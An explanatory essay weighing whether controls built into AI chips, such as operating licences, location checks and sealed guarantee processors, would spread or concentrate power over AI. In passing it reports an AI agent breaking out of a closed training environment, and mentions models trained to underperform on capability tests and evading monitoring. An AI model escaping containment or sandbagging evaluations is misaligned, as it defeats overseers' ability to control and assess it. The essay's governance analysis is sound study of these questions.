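# Would controls built into AI chips concentrate power or spread it?

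## What chip-level controls are and what concentrated power means here

Supporters of controls built into AI chips expect them to spread power over AI, because rival states could use them to check each other's compliance with agreed limits. Critics expect them to concentrate power, because whoever controls the mechanism could switch off most of the world's AI.

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. A chip-level control is a mechanism that verifies, restricts or stops the use of such a chip. It can be built into the chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device) or its enclosure. Researchers usually call it a "hardware-enabled mechanism". Most proposals do not cover phones or laptops. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according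 to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### Why control AI through its chips

The computing power ("compute") behind the leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than any other input to AI. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips are also physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. A chip's operations per second and bandwidth can be measured. Very few firms make chips or the equipment to manufacture them. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML is one of a handful of equipment suppliers.

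None of this favours shared control over one-sided control. If a supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to watch, a government can also pressure it, and whoever can withhold chips can shut others out. Heim and his co-authors acknowledge this and call compute governance a double-edged sword.

Control through chips also has limits, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs, and some powerful systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-4. Control through chips therefore works best on the largest models and on services that run AI for millions of users.

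Export law already restricts who may buy these chips, but it acts at the point of sale, and officials have no reliable way to see who holds a chip afterwards. A control inside the chip would travel with it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, set them up in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China.

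### The main kinds of control

*Location verification* measures how far a chip is from a server in a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China, so the check would have exposed the Malaysian scheme. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip's position less certain. The owner must not be able to read the key, because copying it onto another chip would defeat the check. US bills and an Nvidia tracking tool aim at this kind of control.

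*Workload verification* produces signed records of what a chip has computed. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could use these records to show that a model stayed below that threshold without handing over its code or data. O'Gara and colleagues expect cheats to pad their workloads with irrelevant computation or split them among several data centres.

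An *operating licence* is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops working or works only in a limited way. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version with three parts: the licence, a meter that counts some measure of use such as clock cycles, and a throttle that takes effect when the licensed amount runs out. The issuer's signature prevents forgery. A device number stops the owner from using one licence on many chips, and a rising serial number stops the reuse of old licences. The obvious use is for chips exported to a country where theft is likely, since a stolen chip would soon use up its licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors.

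*Enforced rules* prevent a chip from doing certain work. One such rule caps how many other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed, and only an authorised party can raise the cap. An exporter could then sell chips that buyers can use for ordinary computing but cannot join into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken the cap, as would tampering with a few devices to bridge clusters.

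### How a flexHEG would work

One detailed proposal puts all of these functions into a single device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funder.

Under the proposal, the manufacturer would seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could read and encrypt data and instructions passing in either direction and, in some configurations, block them. Its design would ideally be open source, so that states that don't trust the manufacturer could examine it.

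The enclosure protects both chips from their owner. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes when somebody drills through. The device would then erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that how drastic the response must be depends on the purpose. Evidence of tampering is enough for checking claims about past use, because an owner who fears discovery will be deterred. Enforcing a promise about future use requires destroying the chip, since an owner who no longer minds discovery could otherwise break into the enclosure and keep using it. The tamper response would be self-contained, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

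*Attestation* means signing claims about the device with a key that never leaves the enclosure. It can be used to show how many operations went into a model, but the chips must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The proposed fix is for each device to keep a separate count for each source and pass the whole list along with its data. For a cluster of a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with ordinary traffic. A guarantee processor can then use the list to sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing anything else to the other side.

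The rules in the device will need revision as AI changes, so the guarantee processor accepts new firmware if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. It checks their signatures against public keys stored in its memory. If there are five parties, setting *k* to 5 gives each a veto, while setting *k* to 1 lets any of them rewrite the rules alone. In an international agreement, an approver is a state or bloc whose signature is required for every change. Custody of the signing keys, meaning who holds them and who can compel the holders, matters at least as much as anything in the chip's hardware.

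Owners might ignore an update they disliked, so each update expires after a set period, perhaps three months by an internal clock. The chip then locks or falls back on a baseline ruleset that still permits small-scale or pre-approved work. Operating licences also expire, because a chip's owner decides which messages reach it and could block any command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch. Whoever signs the licences would shut down a flexHEG by declining to sign the next one.

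### Proving, refusing and permitting

The same device can leave its owner almost free or almost powerless, depending on how its makers configure it.

A *verification-only control* lets a user prove facts about a chip's use but cannot block any computation. The user can see what each proof would disclose and may decline to give it. If the user declines, other parties have to respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions or leaving the agreement.

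*Ruleset enforcement* makes every covered chip block computations that break a shared set of rules. A rule might forbid training above some amount of compute unless the model passes a safety test during training. These rules generally apply to everyone, so they are poorly suited to singling out one company or country.

*Discretionary enforcement* lets an authority choose which users' chips to restrict, mainly through operating licences. The authority could be a group rather than a single government. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of chips that run only with the cryptographic consent of several parties.

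Some proposals span more than one category. Location verification is verification-only if the chip only reports its location, but it becomes discretionary enforcement if the chip locks whenever an official server does not respond. A ruleset whose updates expire has a built-in shutdown, because every chip under it depends on someone continuing to sign updates. Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement between verification and imposed rules, the binding commitment, in which owners put their own chips under a rule for a fixed term and cannot lift it early.

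### Whose power, and over whom

The worry about concentrated power is that one actor gains power that is both lasting and unchecked. Chip-level controls could lead to that in three relationships, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Chip-level controls may give one state power over others. Most firms in the chip supply chain are in the United States or allied countries. If the US government alone signed operating licences for the chips those firms make, it could idle another country's data centres by letting the licences lapse. On a large enough scale, this would be a master switch, which is the ability of one actor, or a few acting together, to stop or restrict most of the world's AI chips.

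A government may also gain power over its own people. A ministry that licenses chips could deny computing power to a university, an opposition party's cloud provider or a newspaper that criticizes the government, without passing a law against any of them. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive control of compute could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

A company may also gain power over its rivals and governments. O'Gara and colleagues note that chipmakers could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. For example, some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by buying its gaming chips in bulk and linking them to train AI. Stopping them would be ordinary business, but a chipmaker that could restrict its chips after sale could also slow a competitor's data centre, or bargain with a ministry that depends on its hardware.

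A single control can reduce one of these risks while adding to another. Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training and verify each other's chips, and one then reports that 20,000 chips have gone missing in transit. The chips may be at the bottom of the sea or in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this the missing chips problem and suggest operating licences as one possible solution. If every chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates, that government can show its rival that it has issued none for the missing chips, so nobody can use them. The rival then has less reason to fear a hidden lead and less reason to race, which lowers the risk of one state dominating the other. But the government can now shut off every licensed chip in the country, and Aarne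 and Petrie acknowledge that it could abuse this power over individual users. It is also technically harder to prove that nobody issued a licence than to prove that one exists, which only requires producing it.

### What "net" compares

Almost any strong control creates some new chance of abuse, but whether it raises the overall risk depends on what would happen without it. Net power-concentration risk is therefore how much chip-level controls raise or lower the chance that one actor gains lasting, unchecked power, compared with a stated alternative.

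Whether a licensing scheme raises or lowers the risk of concentrated power depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 10 per cent under the scheme. If chips would otherwise have stayed in many hands, with a risk of 5 per cent, the scheme doubles the risk. If two blocs would otherwise have raced until one dominated, with a risk of 30 per cent, the same chips and licences cut it by two thirds.

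Writers on the subject compare chip-level controls with different alternatives, and they don't always say which. In their simple model of competition between two blocs, Aarne and Petrie assume that without an agreement, one side eventually wins a secure and dominant position, unless a catastrophe comes first. Compared with that outcome, nearly any stable agreement seems to spread power. CNAS compares chip-level controls with blanket export bans and intrusive surveillance. A critic who compares them with the present situation, in which buyers can use their chips fairly freely, will see mostly new restrictions.

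Petrie and colleagues also argue that states will not adopt a comprehensive scheme unless they come to believe that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that states that believe this will impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could then make that oversight more private and more multilateral than it would otherwise be. This is a fair defence of a mature international agreement, but it applies less well to the early stages. In their sketch of how the technology might arrive, the hardware spreads first through US export controls and commercial demand for security, before governments believe AI may be that dangerous. At that point, the realistic alternative to FlexHEGs may be ordinary export law or no new control at all.

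There are three broad positions on whether chip-level controls would concentrate power or spread it. One is that they spread power, because they let rivals keep to limits that none of them would accept on trust. Another is that they concentrate power, because any regime strict enough to bind the world's large data centres gives great power to whoever runs it. The third is that the effect depends on the design. CNAS illustrates this by contrasting Apple's Secure Enclave, which blocks illegitimate software while protecting the customer's privacy, with the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door that let officials read private data.

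## The case that chip-level controls spread power by making limits verifiable

A government that limits its own AI development while a rival continues may give that rival a permanent lead. It will therefore accept a limit only if it can check that the rival is keeping to it too. Petrie and colleagues claim that a chip can solve this problem, and the case that chip-level controls spread power rests on that claim.

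Limits on AI training are hard to verify because the evidence of compliance can reveal valuable secrets. Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An ordinary inspector would want to see training logs, code and a record of what each chip in the data centre was doing. The inspector's government would learn from the same material how to train the model, so inspections could speed up the race by passing technology from the leader to its closest competitor. Arms control has faced the same problem. Aarne and Petrie cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to be open enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but that much openness may leave a state less safe than it would be with no agreement.

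A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether each side had complied, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with such access. They want to use the flexHEG, a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a small guarantee processor, instead of an inspector.

### How a chip could prove a limit and reveal nothing else

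Guarantee processors pass along counts of operations with their data, and these counts would serve as signed receipts. By the end of training, a chain of receipts would link the finished model to the random numbers from which training began.

Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to training a model. A guarantee processor adds these up to 9 × 10²⁵, compares the total with the agreed limit of 10²⁶, and signs a statement that training stayed under the limit. The rival government receives only that statement and checks the signature. It doesn't learn the exact total, the model's design or the training data, because the detailed receipts never leave the developer's devices.

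A proof about one model does not rule out a second, larger model in the same building. Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the operator collects receipts for everything its chips did over a period and shows that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity. If customers' queries took 70 per cent of the capacity, weather simulations 20 per cent and small training runs 5 per cent, and the guarantee processors confirm that the chips stood idle for the remaining 5 per cent, no capacity was left for a secret training run.

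These accounts cover only chips that have guarantee processors. States would still have to watch the factories that make AI chips, keep a register of the chips, and rely on their intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres. A developer could also cheat within the accounts by doing part of the work elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues regard this as an open problem that researchers can probably solve.

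Limits that can't be checked by counting are harder to verify privately. If an agreement requires models to be "safe", a chip can't test for that until someone defines it precisely. The developer might then have to show the detailed receipts in a controlled room to the rival's representative, who could leave with only what they remembered. For testing a model's abilities, a better option is a flexHEG, which could run one side's secret test on the other side's secret model and release only the score. Developers have already built a prototype of this using existing security features in chips.

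This assumes that both governments trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals who can't agree on a single design could put two guarantee processors in each enclosure, one from each bloc, and have the device lock whenever their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would be of little use without a matching one in the other. The blocs could also nest their enclosures, one inside the other. This duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the hardware's price, which seems small beside what the states would be trying to protect. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a compromised batch of 1,000.

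### What rivals could promise each other

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that verification could support. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead, provided it doesn't use its lead to threaten other states' independence.

The simplest balance-of-power guarantee is a cap on the compute, data or size of each model. It limits whoever could have trained the largest models, which helps rivals with fewer chips. That benefit may not last, because better algorithms would keep improving the models allowed under the cap, and AI already helps to find better algorithms. A state with more chips could run more AI research assistants and pull ahead without breaking the rule.

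A cap of 10²⁶ training operations per model would have allowed most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that December that each of these models had taken fewer operations than that to train, and often far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). To preserve a balance of power, a cap would have to start lower and come down as algorithms improved, and each reduction would require another negotiation.

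Aarne and Petrie consider two ways to close the gap. States could limit the total compute in each other's data centres, which would weaken the chip-rich state's advantage in research. This would require good tracking of chip sales but no controls inside the chips. States could also cap what models are able to do, which is closer to what they fear. This would require tests that a developer couldn't defeat by training a model to underperform, and nobody yet knows how to build them.

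Another option is to share the leading models. The state that develops a model would encrypt it so that only particular flexHEG devices in another state could run it. The receiving state could use the model in private, and the developer could not take it back. In return, the developer would know that nobody could copy the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards. Lagging states would get to use a technology they could not build, and the leader would keep its methods secret and could charge a market price.

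Sharing would spread the use of AI more than control over it. The receiving state would get a finished model without the ability to make the next one, and a leader with more chips could run more copies. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could easily enforce a duty to share, because something like a trusted escrow agent would have to hold each model before its release. They expect enforcement to come mostly from ordinary diplomatic pressure. The receiving state's access would be irrevocable only if its chips could keep running without somebody else's signature. A baseline ruleset that permanently permits approved models could allow this, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the controls.

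A mutual veto would give lagging states more direct power. In its simplest form, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. A narrower veto, covering only large new deployments or training runs that go beyond existing models, would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. Its value is in bargaining, because a state that has fallen behind could ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, and the leader would have a reason to listen. They compare it to a milder version of deterrence by sabotage, in which states threaten to attack each other's AI projects.

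The veto is perhaps the clearest case of a chip-level control that spreads power, because it gives influence to states that would otherwise have little. But only states that hold a veto gain this influence. If two blocs have vetoes, a country outside both gains no say over either, and its own data centres may depend on licences from both. A veto holder could also use its veto to extract concessions unrelated to AI safety.

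The most ambitious way to guarantee a balance of power would be to move all leading AI development into one international project and use chip-level controls to verify that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere. Every member would have a share in the strongest models. But with only one developer, the distribution of power would depend on how the members governed the project.

#### Sovereignty guarantees and their authors' doubts

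Most of these arrangements require the leading state to give up a large advantage, but a sovereignty guarantee requires less. The leader could keep developing AI and enjoy most of the benefits, but it would promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons of other kinds. Nuclear powers and their allies would gain from the promise about deterrents, while states without nuclear protection would need the promise about weapons. In either case, the leader would keep its lead, and the others would gain some assurance that it wouldn't conquer or coerce them.

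Aarne and Petrie seriously doubt that anyone could verify such promises. States can name some dangerous technologies in advance, such as advanced missile defence, which a treaty once restricted. But AI might produce an unforeseen way to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch or stop them in flight. Ruling that out would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. This might be more feasible than it sounds if AI running on flexHEGs eventually did most research, but it would still be very intrusive.

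Weapons raise similar difficulties. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI can tell attack from defence and will not take part in an attack, but they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their study. The distinction itself is unclear, since a state may regard a strike on missiles in enemy territory as defensive.

Their strongest doubt is that by the time an unforeseen weapon appears, the lagging state may be so far behind in technology and wealth that it can't insist on anything. Lagging states would therefore do better to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Leading states would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, if they could make it credible. This suggests that the promises leading states find easiest to make also do the least to spread power.

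### When an agreement would hold

A common objection to AI agreements is that each side could gain too much by cheating. Aarne and Petrie answer it with a simple model of two blocs that have already signed an agreement. Either bloc can keep to it or defect by secretly breaking the rules. Once the other bloc discovers the defection, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without restraint. The model has three quantities:

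- U(W) is the value to a bloc of winning the race without a catastrophe, relative to the value of the agreement, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1. If U(W) is 1.5, winning is worth half as much again as keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war, a disastrous misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it.
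- P(W|D) is the probability that a bloc wins the race if it defects first and no catastrophe occurs. It is close to 0.5 if the other side finds out at once, and higher if the defector has time to build a lead.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. A bloc that defects therefore gets something of value only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P(doom), and the bloc then wins, which has a probability of P(W|D). Multiplying these by the value of winning gives the expected value of defecting. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 for certain, so the agreement holds if

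U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Rearranging this gives the highest chance of winning at which a bloc would still keep its word:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The right-hand side is then 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, so a bloc would defect only if it thought it had about a three-in-four chance of winning. If chips reveal cheating within days, a defector can hardly build up such an advantage. How quickly chips would reveal cheating, and whether proofs or enforced rules make an agreement more stable, depends on the design.

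The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.56, and even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. The table gives the threshold for P(W|D) at several values of U(W). Where the threshold is below 0.5, a bloc would rather race from an even start than keep the agreement.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.3 |
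|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Aarne and Petrie also mistakenly state that cooperation is stable whatever P(W|D) is once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The agreement is hardest to sustain when a defector is certain to win. P(W|D) is then 1, and their own inequality requires P(doom) to exceed 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct bound is 33 per cent and theirs is 67 per cent, so they understate how stable the agreement would be. When U(W) is 4, the correct bound is 75 per cent and theirs is 25 per cent, so the mistake makes an agreement that would collapse look safe.

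#### How much the inputs can bear

The figure of 1.5 is a compromise between two views of what states want. If states value territory and resources in proportion to how much they hold, Aarne and Petrie put U(W) between 2 and 10, because a state that now has a tenth of everything could have ten times as much by taking it all. If states mainly want to keep what they have, U(W) is close to 1. The agreement is fairly robust when U(W) is near 1 but hopeless when it is near 10. This is a problem for the overall case, because the states most eager to dominate are the ones that others most need an agreement to restrain.

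The figure for P(doom) has more support, though not a great deal. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 per cent because the survey's figure allows for the possibility that states will cooperate, and because it probably leaves out lesser disasters such as a war over AI. They add that governments wouldn't be negotiating if they thought the risk was very low. But the model depends on what governments believe the risk to be, and two governments may believe quite different things.

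#### Two equal players

The model's case for an agreement is strongest when neither side is ahead. Suppose one bloc already has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race. With the standard figures, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement is worth, so it stays out. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a leader might still join, and in the model it would if P(doom) were above about 17 per cent.

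They also suggest that the weaker bloc could offer concessions. Racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to that bloc, so it could give up a lot and still be better off with an agreement. Verification can make the agreement credible, but the leader would still enter it on better terms than its rival and might keep part of its lead.

The model has only two players, so it leaves out other problems. A third bloc outside the agreement could overtake both members while they held back. If it joined, there would be one more government that might cheat. The model also omits countries that belong to none of the blocs, so an outcome that scores 1 for each of the two players could leave everyone else with no influence over AI. Power would then be less concentrated than under a single winner, but only two blocs would hold it.

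#### Losing as badly as possible

By setting the value of losing at 0, the model treats domination by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or the loss of human control. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is probably unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing has a value of U(L), the condition becomes

(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × U(L)] < 1.

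If losing is half as good as the agreement, U(L) is 0.5. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the threshold for P(W|D) then falls from 0.74 to 0.61. With U(W) at 2, it falls from 0.56 to 0.41, so two evenly matched blocs would both rather race than keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect the change to make defection "somewhat more tempting" in some cases, but with these figures it can decide whether the agreement holds. An agreement is most likely to last when each rival considers the other's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe.

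Fixing the agreement's value at 1 in the model also assumes that the agreement works as intended, which leaves out the chance that one side captures the controls. Real violations are seldom as clear as the model's single choice between keeping and breaking the rules. A state might refuse one inspection, or quietly research ways to defeat the enclosure. If inspectors found one secret data centre, they would suspect there were others, although the offender could try to restore trust by accepting closer inspection for a while.

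### AI companies' own proposals for shared limits

Companies face a similar problem to states. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). In November, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its competitor OpenAI, proposed a way to measure such a slowdown. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

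Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of the score had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

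On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI reported that it was put at a real competitive disadvantage when it halted training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

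Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o3 scored 149.

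Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its score look worse without weakening the model. He said the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Checking conflicts with secrecy here too. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Outsiders also can't easily reproduce the scores, because OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase. A device that ran the test privately and signed the result could help with both problems.

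It could not so easily detect a developer gaming the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the developer's training algorithms and data, which a rival government is least likely to be allowed to see.

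Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms, some of which the limit would stop them from using. A company that broke the limit could then advance very quickly. A state could do the same, and in Aarne and Petrie's model that speed could raise the first defector's chance of winning.

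Designers of chip-level controls therefore face a difficult choice of what to measure. Operations are relatively easy to count and hard to disguise, but recent models show that a developer can do a lot with few of them. Kaplan's measures are closer to what people fear about AI, but they are much harder for a chip to certify.

The companies' proposals are good evidence that leading developers want limits that bind their competitors too, but weaker evidence that controls are needed inside chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a US regulator could appoint auditors and punish violations, but the US and China have no common regulator. Altman and Pachocki have also proposed an international organisation that could slow the development of leading models when necessary, as The Decoder reported. That organisation would need some way to check what each country's data centres were doing.

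## The case that chip-level controls give their holder power over the world's AI

Critics of chip-level controls fear something close to an organisation that could inspect every country's data centres and slow them down when necessary. They argue that the ability to stop other people's AI is a form of power, and that this power grows as more of life depends on AI.

### From dependence to coercion

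Economies and armies come to rely on AI, much as they rely on electricity. AI runs on specialised chips, and under a licensing scheme those chips stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Whoever grants that permission can therefore put pressure on everyone who depends on the chips.

Often the holder of the controls would only need to threaten to use them. Suppose a country runs its hospitals, banks and air defences on 500,000 imported chips whose licences must be renewed every 90 days. Shortly before trade talks, an official of the issuing government mentions that renewals are under review. The importing country can't replace 500,000 chips in 90 days, so it gives way, even though nobody has switched anything off or broken an agreement. The public may never hear of the threat.

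A threat to withhold a licence is easier to believe than most other threats, because the issuer loses very little at the time by refusing to sign and can sign the next day if it gets what it wants. A naval blockade, by contrast, ties up ships and may start a war.

Sharing control reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a majority of three blocs must approve any extension of the rules their chips run on. Two blocs could refuse an extension together and make demands of the third, but their own chips would expire too, which gives them a reason to settle. A government that issues every licence alone lacks that reason because it can keep renewing the licences for its own chips.

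Parts of this argument already hold. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses the company's processors, though many of these might fall outside a licensing scheme for data-centre chips. But the chips do not yet need permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the technical readiness of 20 governance mechanisms and found that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Even if they had started in 2026, controls that widespread could hardly exist before the early 2030s.

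### The chokepoint that already exists

The most advanced AI chips all depend on American technology at some stage of production. The US government uses that dependence, through its foreign direct product rule, to forbid manufacturers anywhere in the world from making AI chips for Chinese designers. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 article in an Oxford journal of international affairs, points out that the US government could impose chip-level controls in the same way, by making them a condition of export. It would not need any other government's agreement to do so.

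The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits, gives some idea of how much restraint others can expect from whoever holds such a chokepoint. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. These reversals suggest that the US government wasn't set on cutting its rival off completely, but a buyer could not plan a data centre around its decisions.

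Companies have been more restrained. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that the few large firms that rent out computing power do not seem to have used their position for political ends, but that this may change.

A ban on sales affects only future purchases, so the chips a country already has keep running. Licences would extend the exporter's leverage to every controlled chip already installed, including those the buyer paid for years ago.

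This leverage would weaken with use. Vipra argues that US restrictions have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and that China has made more progress than experts predicted. India and the European Union are also investing in open chip designs to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that makes its own chips can eventually escape the exporter's licences. Most countries cannot make their own, so the exporter would be able to coerce the weakest states for longest.

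### Arbitrary control by chipmakers and Washington

Vipra also worries that chip-level controls would weaken buyers' ownership of their hardware. Buyers of digital films and books get only a licence, so the seller can restrict or delete what they paid for. With chip-level controls, chip designers, chip manufacturers or the US government could similarly decide what a company or university may use its hardware for. She expects this to discourage new competitors in a market with so few suppliers.

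She is equally sceptical that the controls would help rivals trust each other. If the United States alone puts the controls into chips, nobody else can verify that it isn't also making chips without them, or that it hasn't kept a secret way in. She cites international relations research that treats trust as something states need before they can reach an agreement, and on that view controls imposed by one side can't create it.

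This objection is strong against the controls Vipra had in mind, which Washington imposes through export law. It is weaker against the later proposal to put two guarantee processors in each enclosure, one from each bloc. But that design protects only the blocs that supply a processor. Aarne and Petrie say other countries could trust it as long as they trusted the two blocs not to collude.

Vipra predicts that the controls will fail because their targets will develop their own chips, but also that the controls will give governments and companies lasting power. These predictions are in some tension, but both could come true. China might escape the controls while a small firm in Nairobi or Ohio remained under them.

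### Permanent rule at home

A government could also use the controls against its own people. Supporters of slowing AI down often weigh a large risk of catastrophe against a delay that hardly matters over the very long run. Critics answer that this comparison depends on how governments would bring about the delay. Strict control of the world's computing power would require severe measures, and computing power is extremely valuable, so whoever ran the controls would be very powerful.

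If governments set up such a system while democracy is in decline, its operators are more likely to use it to stay in power for good. The result could be a permanent authoritarian society. Critics who take this view think such a society might be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering and the loss of human liberty.

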